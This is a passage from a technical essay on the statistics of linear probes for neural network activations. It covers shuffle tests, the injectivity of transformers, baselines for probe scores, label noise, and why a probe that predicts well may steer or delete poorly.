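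A planted signal may also be easier or harder to find than a natural one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) addresses this with a known positive, a model fine-tuned to report the interventions that the experiment tests for. The equivalent for probing is a second concept that earlier probes have read from the same activations, tested with the same number of examples. The paper also reports a mistake in its pass criterion, which required the result to beat the largest value from any shuffle. That maximum grows with the number of shuffles, so running more shuffles makes the test harder to pass. Comparing the result with a fixed percentile of the shuffled values avoids this problem.

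### Why no test can rule out everything

A test that detects planted signals may still miss others, and no choice of test removes this limitation. Shuffling controls the false alarm rate of any independence test. But Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, prove that for every such test, there are dependences of a given strength that it almost never detects.

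Cosine waves illustrate their bound. Suppose one activation and the target are both uniform between 0 and 1, and some cosine wave in the activation has a correlation of 0.1 with some cosine wave in the target. A test aimed at the right pair of waves would easily detect this in 1,600 examples, since the correlation is four times its chance standard deviation. But with 100,000 possible frequencies for each variable, there are 10¹⁰ pairs. The bound then implies that for any test with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a pair that the test detects less than 6% of the time.

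The solution is to assume that the dependence is smooth, meaning that the target's distribution changes gradually with the activations. Berrett and colleagues construct a permutation test that is close to the best possible under such an assumption. Fitting a small neural network or a quadratic implicitly relies on a similar assumption.

It is even harder to test whether the activations add information about the target beyond what another variable, such as features of the text, provides. This is a test of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if the other variable is continuous, a test whose false-alarm rate never exceeds 5% has at most a 5% chance of detecting any dependence. Roughly, this is because no two examples share the same value of a continuous variable, so the test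 can never hold it fixed. The variable's distant decimal places could also carry all the information that links the activations to the target, and no finite sample would reveal this.

The theorem does not apply if the other variable takes only a few values, because the researcher can test each value separately. For continuous variables, Shah and Peters propose regressing both quantities on the other variable and testing whether the residuals correlate. This test controls the false alarm rate if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the regressions fit, which researchers are at least used to judging.

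### A network that keeps its whole input

There is also a problem with the definition of an absent concept, which requires that no function of the activations predicts the target. In a language model such a function nearly always exists. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely give different prompts different activations at the last token. The argument runs as follows:

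- Fix two prompts. The squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, a very smooth kind of function. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
- It is not zero everywhere, since some choice of weights separates the two prompts. Random initial weights then separate them with probability 1.
- A step of gradient descent almost never squeezes a region with volume onto a set without any, so the prompts remain separate after training.

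The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions and step sizes below 1. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two prompts with the same activations. They then recovered prompts from GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens at each position until the activations matched. This exactly reproduced all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long. The method needs the activations at every position of a layer, and they leave efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work.

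If the prompt determines the target, then the last token's activations determine it too, and the absent part of the error is exactly zero, even in a network with random weights. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that a probe never fails because information is missing. This is correct in their sense, but it gives little help in interpreting a probe. For example, if every possible prompt were labeled with a random number, a lookup table from activations to labels would exist, but no learner could predict the label of a prompt it had not seen.

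*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes strict invertibility from whether anyone can find an inverse in practice, and uses the latter. Calling a concept absent should likewise mean that a stated class of functions, trained on a stated amount of data, cannot extract it.

Numerical precision is another reason for this. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no two prompts with identical activations, but the activations of the hardest prompts to distinguish could get considerably closer together with longer contexts and with aggressive quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. Nikolaou and colleagues saw the smallest distances grow when they quantized three models, so the effect of quantization is unsettled.

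Some concepts can still be absent in the strict sense. The theorem does not apply to a probe that reads activations at a token before the relevant text, or that averages them over positions. Activations also cannot determine a fact that the prompt leaves open.

### Predicting the spread but not the average

Both residual checks test whether the target's conditional mean depends on the activations. For a yes-or-no target, this mean is the probability of a yes, so if it is the same for all activations, the target is independent of them. The same is true of a categorical target if the researcher checks the indicator of every class.

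A numerical target can have a constant conditional mean and still depend on the activations. Shah and Peters give an example that fits probing well. Let a and N be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let T = a·N. The target averages zero at every value of a, so no function of a predicts T better than a constant does. But the target's standard deviation given a is |a|, so it varies widely when a is far from zero and hardly at all when a is close to zero. The best estimate of T² from a is therefore a², with an R² of 0.25.

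The remedy is to run both checks again with the squared residual as the target. If they succeed, the activations contain information about the size of the probe's errors, though not their sign. This can still miss some dependence, because the residual's distribution can change shape while its mean and variance stay fixed. Testing whether the activations predict if the residual exceeds each of several thresholds covers more of the distribution. The shuffled comparison should then include every target tried, just as it should include every learner when several are used.

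### Did the input contain the information?

A convincing null result leaves open whether the network failed to extract the concept or never received it. Let I be the network's full input. A deterministic network computes its activations from I, so the absent part of the error splits in two:

E[Var(T | a)] = E[Var(T | I)] + (E[Var(T | a)] − E[Var(T | I)]).

E[Var(T | I)] is the variance in T that cannot be predicted from the input, and the bracketed term is the variance added by information the network lost. The injectivity theorem implies that the bracketed term is zero for last-token activations, but when it is estimated with real learners, it also includes whatever they cannot extract.

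Garg turns this into a scale for probe scores. The floor is the best R² from simple inputs that the researcher specifies, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best R² from the full input, which is 1 − E[Var(T | I)]/Var(T). The normalised score is

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Hai and Li's model of a corpus where 30% of the texts carry a gender marker, the ceiling on R² is about 0.3, so a probe with an R² of 0.27 would recover 90% of the available information. But a search for words like "he" and "she" might also reach 0.3. The floor would then equal the ceiling, and no probe score could show that the probed model had inferred anything beyond the wording.

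Garg tested the scale on small transformers trained to combine the results of scientific studies. Each input lists the studies' estimates of an effect and their sampling variances. The right weight for each study depends on its sampling variance and on how much the true effect differs between studies, which the network has to infer. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total weight, and the floor used only the sampling variances. Garg could compute the ceiling exactly because the data came from a known formula. The computation averages over every possible amount of variation between studies, in proportion to its probability given the input.

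Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise dominated.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Exact ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

R² fell because the shifted inputs contained less information about the variation between studies. The representation does not appear to be damaged, even though the network's prediction error rose twelvefold, because the probe recovered about 80% of the available range in both cases. A higher floor could also have narrowed that range, if the target had come to depend almost entirely on the sampling variances, but the floor rose by only 0.08.

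The exact ceiling is usually unavailable, and an estimate can mislead. When Garg estimated the ceiling for the original data with a linear formula on hand-made features of the input, the result was 0.63 instead of 0.82. Measured against that lower ceiling, a linear probe seemed to recover 95% of the range. Underestimating the ceiling makes the network look better than it is, so the estimate should come from the strongest learner possible.

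### Published probes against a floor

For real language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1 and estimated floors from the text alone. The table shows the results for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of places and dates. The floor here is how well a learner can predict the place or date from short letter sequences in the name. The paired values are for Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Target | Floor | Probe R² | Normalised score |
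|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Dates of headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

At world scale, spelling explains a surprising amount, but the models clearly add to it. In New York City, where names often include boroughs and street numbers, the probes do no better than spelling alone. This does not show that the models lack a map of the city. The smaller model's probe scored below the spelling baseline although the name was in the prompt, so the probe evidently missed information that the activations contained.

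The choice of floor can reverse the conclusion drawn from a probe's score. In Othello, a learner given only the square and the move number predicts the square's state with an accuracy of 0.62. Adding who last played there, and when, raises this to 0.80, without any calculation of which discs have flipped. The linear probe for black and white has an accuracy of 0.74, which recovers 33% of the range above the lower floor and −30% above the higher one. Adding the activations to the placement features did not improve linear accuracy for black and white, but it raised accuracy for mine and yours from 0.81 to 0.99. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score.

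Probes for the truth of statements did much better than a text-only learner when both had to transfer between datasets. After training on comparisons of numbers, the published probes reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while the text-only learner was at chance (0.49). The best published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status reached 0.94 to 0.98, little better than the text-only learner's 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written the conversations in this data to reveal those attributes, so we cannot tell from it whether the probed model forms a representation of its user.

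These normalised scores are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 lowers them, and a stronger text-only learner would lower them further by raising the floors. The floor is easy to compute because it needs only the inputs and labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar text-only baseline alongside its shuffled-label control. Such a baseline is especially informative when a probe fails. If word counts predict the target but the activations seem not to, the input contained the information and the problem is in the network or the probe.

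### Noise in the labels

Labels add a third source of error that no probe can remove. Let T = V + e, where V is the true quantity and e is a labelling error with mean zero, independent of V and the input. The absent part then becomes

E[Var(T | a)] = Var(e) + E[Var(V | I)] + (E[Var(V | a)] − E[Var(V | I)]).

Labelling the same examples twice measures Var(e). If two annotators make independent errors of equal variance, V cancels when we subtract one label from the other, and

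Var(e) = ½E[(T₁ − T₂)²].

The correlation between the two sets of labels is Var(V)/Var(T), which is also the highest R² that any predictor of a single label can reach. In the earlier birth-year example, V had variance 400 and the clerical errors had variance 100, so this limit is 0.8. Dividing the observed R² of 0.64 by 0.8 gives the probe's R² for the true years, 0.80. Averaging four independent labels per example would raise the limit to 400/425, or 0.94. Garg notes that neuroscientists use the same idea when they compare a model of neural responses with the part of the response that repeats across identical trials.

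Suppose each annotator independently flips the correct yes-or-no label with probability q. Two annotators will disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of the examples. If they disagree on 18%, q is 0.1, and by the earlier calculation for equally common classes, R² cannot exceed 0.64.

Repeated labelling cannot reveal mistakes that the annotators share. If two annotators copy birth years from the same faulty reference book, their labels agree perfectly and the estimated noise is zero. Labels from separate sources give a better estimate, though those sources may both rely on the same older one.

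## What residuals cannot show: whether the model uses the direction

Both residual checks concern prediction, so a linear probe can pass them and extract all the linear information that the activations carry about a target even if its weight vector points in a direction that has no effect on the network's output. Researchers often treat the weight vector as the direction in which the network stores a concept. They add it to the activations to change the network's behaviour (steering), or delete it to see what breaks. The theory of the best linear estimate doesn't support either use.

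### Weights and patterns

The best weights are Σ⁻¹c. The factor Σ⁻¹ makes noise in different coordinates cancel, so a coordinate can have a large weight just because it measures the noise, as a₂ = N did in the earlier example. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned neuroscientists about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, because many took a large weight on a recording channel as a sign that the channel picks up the brain process under study.

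In one of their examples, two classes are equally common. The coordinate a₁ averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while a₂ has the same distribution in both and so contains no information about the class by itself. Within each class the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so the uninformative coordinate gets the larger one. Within a class, a₁ tends to be too high when a₂ is low, and adding 2a₂ cancels some of that noise. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to

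1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42,

and R² rises from 0.69 to 0.84.

Haufe and colleagues convert weights into what they call an activation pattern:

p = Σw / Var(wᵀa).

Each entry is a coordinate's covariance with the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. It gives the average change in that coordinate when the prediction rises by 1. In the example, the difference between the classes raises the total variance of a₁ to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. With w = (1, 2),

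Σw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0).

The prediction has variance 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only a₁ differs between the classes.

For a least-squares probe, Σw = c, so the pattern is proportional to the activations' covariances with the target, and we can calculate its direction without fitting a probe. With a ridge penalty, Σw = c − (λ/n)w, which differs slightly from c. The weights and the pattern point the same way only if the weight vector lies along a principal direction of the activations, as it always does after whitening.

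Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels containing a weak signal, a strong distractor and noise. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A penalty on squared weights raised this to 0.76, and converting the weights into patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the weight vectors had large entries in a region where the signal was absent. These entries recurred across 100 repetitions, so a significance test would not have ruled them out.

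The same gap appears in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained logistic probes on activations from step-by-step reasoning. The probes predicted whether an activation vector would produce the right answer when transplanted into a run where the model must answer immediately. The probes' weights did not point along the difference between the class means, which is the direction of the least-squares pattern, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built their intervention directions from class means instead.

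We cannot tell from a pattern what the network uses either. The weights in the example match a later layer's computation exactly if that layer computes a₁ + 2a₂, but not if it uses a₁ alone. The joint distribution of activations and target is the same in both cases, so no residual can distinguish them.

### A probe that predicts well and steers badly

Emneby and colleagues tested this by intervening on two networks. One is a four-layer transformer with 64 activations per position, which Shai and colleagues trained in 2024 on sequences from a random process called Mess3. The process moves among three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires the belief, meaning the probabilities of the three states given the symbols so far. The belief can be calculated exactly, so it is a good target for a probe. Emneby and colleagues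 used every sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so their main fits have no sampling error.

To steer this network, they chose a new belief and made the smallest edit to the activations that moved the probe's prediction by the required amount. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the network's next-symbol probabilities after the edit and those the new belief implies.

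The other network is Llama-2-7B, probed at layer 8 for birth year. The prompts ended in "was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. For pairs of people, the intervention replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the other person's. If the model uses that direction, its expected decade should move to the other person's. Here the intervention loss is the mean squared error in decades.

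They compared unpenalised least squares with the ridge probe that had the lowest intervention loss among about a dozen penalties. As a reference they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until such swaps have the right effect on the output, without optimising for prediction.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
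|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

In the small transformer, the ridge probe's prediction error is 42 times that of least squares, but its intervention loss is 110 times lower. Steering with the least-squares probe barely changes the output. In Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe's loss is 13.7, the same as without intervention, while the ridge probe reduces the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7. The DAS direction steers best, although a linear readout from it explains only 31% of the variance in birth year.

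The variances explain much of this. To change a probe's prediction by one standard deviation, we have to move the activations by one standard deviation along the probe's direction. In the small transformer, that distance is about 0.0001 for least squares and 2.3 for ridge. The least-squares probe multiplies a tiny variation by an enormous weight, so a tiny edit is enough to change its prediction but hardly affects the rest of the network. In Llama-2-7B, swapping the component between two random people typically changes the activations by 0.2 along the least-squares direction and by 2.8 along the ridge direction. The test is still a fair measure of use, since it copies values that occur naturally, but it cannot show what a larger push along the same direction would do.

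One direction in the small transformer has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ and holds 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. A variance that small could be rounding error, and the weight there contributes almost nothing to the predictions. But removing that direction would not fix the probe, because the variance along the remaining weights is only about 10⁻⁷. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the seven principal directions that hold over 99.9% of the squared weight and found nothing that affected the output. The same search in Llama-2-7B covered 100 directions but only 35% of the squared weight, so its result is less conclusive.

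Sampling error is part of the explanation in Llama-2-7B. Of the 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. About 11 would fall outside that range by chance, so perhaps a hundred directions carry linear information that this test can detect. Least squares still puts weight on all 4,096, and the most on those with the lowest variance. Its error on held-out prompts was 0.38, against 0.28 for ridge, so ordinary validation would have revealed the problem.

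Validation would not have helped with the small transformer. The least-squares probe had a lower error on held-out sequences than the ridge probe (0.00043 versus 0.0049), but it was still inert. Its low-variance directions covary with the belief in new data too, even though the output does not depend on them. Emneby and colleagues do not determine where this covariance comes from.

### Why the better steering probe fails the linear check

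This conflict can arise when a faint direction carries real information. For example, let T have variance 1 and N be independent noise with variance 0.1. The activations are a₁ = T + N and a₂ = N/100, and the later layers use only a₁. The best linear estimate of T is a₁ − 100a₂, which equals T exactly, so its residual is zero and it passes every check. But the smallest edit that raises its prediction by 1 changes a₁ by only 0.0001, so the output barely changes.

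If we now fit a ridge probe with λ/n = 0.01, its weights are 0.90 and −0.09 and its R² is 0.91. The smallest edit that raises its prediction by 1 raises a₁ by 1.1, which is close to ideal. But its residual has a correlation of −0.94 with a₂, so under the linear residual check we would reject this probe and refit it, which would ruin it for steering.

The check is correct that a better linear predictor exists. A principal direction's contribution to R² depends on its correlation with the target, not on its variance, so driving the residual's cross-covariance to zero means using every direction, however low its variance. A researcher who wants to know whether the information is present should do that. Steering may require a different probe. For that purpose, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention, whereas Gao and colleagues' RAPTOR chooses it by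 validation accuracy.

Another option is to keep the best weights for prediction but steer along the pattern. In this example the pattern is (1, 0), and moving along it by 1 raises a₁ by exactly 1. With real data, however, bringing the probe's direction too close to the pattern can make steering worse. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance vector c, which is the direction of the least-squares pattern. In Llama-2-7B, steering improved up to λ = 10,000 and then got worse.

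Sampling error along high-variance directions is one likely reason. The largest principal direction has a standard deviation of 160, so with 8,000 prompts its covariance with birth year would typically be about 1.8 by chance. A direction with variance 4 and a true correlation of 0.5 has a covariance of only 1. The estimated pattern can therefore point largely along a direction unrelated to birth year. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn that strong artefacts in recordings can dominate the covariances even when they correlate only slightly with the target. A moderate penalty avoids this problem because it still divides by the variance along high-variance directions, and it also limits the weights on low-variance ones.

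Steering the small transformer also worked less well with very large penalties, but that may have a simpler cause. A larger penalty shrinks the probe's weights, so changing its prediction by a given amount takes a larger edit, which can overshoot. The swaps in Llama-2-7B do not depend on the length of the weight vector.

These experiments cover one toy network and one attribute in one language model. Even the best directions left a substantial intervention loss in Llama-2-7B, though part of that loss may come from birth years the model has not learned. The theory explains why least squares tends to choose inert directions, but it does not prove that ridge finds the directions the network uses. It also applies to numerical targets, whereas most published probes are classifiers.

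*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a classifier probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Some of the features this probe uses do affect the model's answers, but the weight vector alone does not show which ones.

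### Deleting the direction

Another common test deletes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the network's performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the deletion often leaves the information in place. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the parity of a binary string, a new probe fitted after the deletion was usually as accurate as the original. In one case, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

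The difference between weights and patterns explains how this can happen. Deleting the weight direction removes all covariance with the target only if the weights are parallel to c. In the example with the faint coordinate, the deletion leaves a₁ almost untouched, and a refitted probe still has an R² of 0.91. Subtracting the pattern times the centred prediction does remove the covariance:

Cov(a − p·ℓ(a), T) = c − p·Var(ℓ(a)) = c − c = 0.

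This is the edit that LEACE makes when the target is a single number.

Jiang instead deleted one probe direction after another until no linear probe beat chance or a limit was reached, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had reduced the small networks' accuracy by less than 5%. Deleting the whole subspace removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces removed at most 4%. A researcher who relied on the single deletion would have concluded that the networks did not need the information.

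Jiang also measured the variance along the deleted direction. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% drop from deleting it was uninformative. Deleting the subspace removed 89% of that model's accuracy above chance.

The subspace test has limitations. In the pretrained models, the new probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the limit of 256 deleted directions. On a bracket-depth task, deleting large random subspaces also did serious damage, so the comparison has to use fewer directions. In one parity run, the new probe was at chance after the deletion, but the network still solved the task. A nonlinear encoding may have survived, as it can after LEACE.

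### Predicting the activations from the target

An intervention tests what happens downstream of the activations. A separate question is how much of the activations the target accounts for, and a high R² does not show this either way. A wide layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate any sufficiently smooth target. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* proves that the squared error of the best such sum falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the layer's width. A linear probe can therefore succeed because the layer is wide, even if the network is untrained.

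The paper's main remedy is reverse prediction. It fits a linear formula that predicts the activations from the target variables and calculates the share of the activations' total variance that the formula explains. For a single target, this reverse R² uses the same cross-covariance as the probe. If ρᵢ is the target's correlation with the coordinate along principal direction i, and sᵢ is the variance there, then

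forward R² = Σᵢρᵢ²

reverse R² = Σᵢsᵢρᵢ² / Σᵢsᵢ.

The forward score is the score of the best linear probe, and it counts every direction equally. The reverse score weights each direction by its variance, so it is low if the target appears only in low-variance directions.

The simulation mentioned earlier feeds 256 random cosine functions of two variables into a network, which here has 1,024 activations. All three versions of the network below have a forward R² of 1.000 for the two variables.

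| Network | Reverse R² |
|---|---|
| Trained to report the variables, with a penalty on large weights | 0.9935 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | about 0.2 |

Predictions from r variables can vary in at most r directions, so the reverse score has an upper limit: the fraction of variance in the r largest principal directions. Dividing by this limit is meant to make different networks comparable, but it can also hide differences. In the random network, the top two directions hold about 25% of the variance, so its score of 0.2 is around 80% of the limit. The raw score separates the random network from the trained ones much more clearly.

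Trained image models fall between these extremes. For the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes, DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18. With random weights, the reverse R² was 0.02 and the forward R² depended heavily on the ridge penalty. It was 0.33 with a fixed penalty, which shrinks the low-variance random activations most, and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. Among three sizes of DINOv3, probes decoded positions better from the largest than from the smallest, but the largest had a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257), presumably because it also represents more information other than position.

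A target can be encoded perfectly and still have a low reverse score. In the earlier network, a₁ has variance 1 and the faint target is proportional to a₂, which has variance 0.01. The reverse R² is therefore 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, but a later layer with a large weight on a₂ could still depend on it completely.

Curvature also lowers the score. Suppose the activations consist only of the cosine and sine of the day of the week, as in the earlier circle. Predicting them linearly from the day number gives a reverse R² of 0.33, even though the day fully determines them. Predicting them from the cosine and sine of the day's angle would give 1. The coding of the variables also mattered on standard image benchmarks, where in two of six comparisons it determined whether the trained or the random network had the higher reverse score.

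*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses reverse prediction to compare several features at once. It predicts a speech model's activations from acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and word meaning, then removes one set of features and measures how much less variance the rest explain. This controls for linear overlap between the sets. In wav2vec2, a probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but speech sounds explained more of the activations' variance. After the model was fine-tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers with some success, but speech sounds explained almost none of the variance that the other features left unexplained.

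Shen and colleagues caution that these rankings depend on how many numbers describe each feature and how detailed they are. They also point out that the method is observational, so a feature that accounts for most of a layer's variance might have no effect on the output.

### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | What a result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which activations vary with the target? | Convert the weights into a pattern | Whether later layers use them |
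| How much of the activations' variance does the target explain? | Reverse prediction, compared with a random network | Faint or curved encodings, and any effect on the output |
| Does the output change correctly when we change a direction? | Swap or steer, compared with random directions of similar variance | Whether other directions also carry the target |
| Does the network need the linear information at this layer? | Delete it, refit a probe to confirm, and compare with random subspaces | Nonlinear information |

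The causal interpretation also depends on where the target comes from. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives separate rules for targets that are stimuli and targets that are responses. If a researcher randomly varies a fact in the prompt, the covariance between that fact and the activations is an effect of the prompt. If the target is the model's answer, the activations may have caused the answer, or both may depend on something earlier in the computation.

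Interventions can also find an influence where a probe fails. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at these positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer activations may carry an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute the count, so a better probe for the count might still find nothing there.
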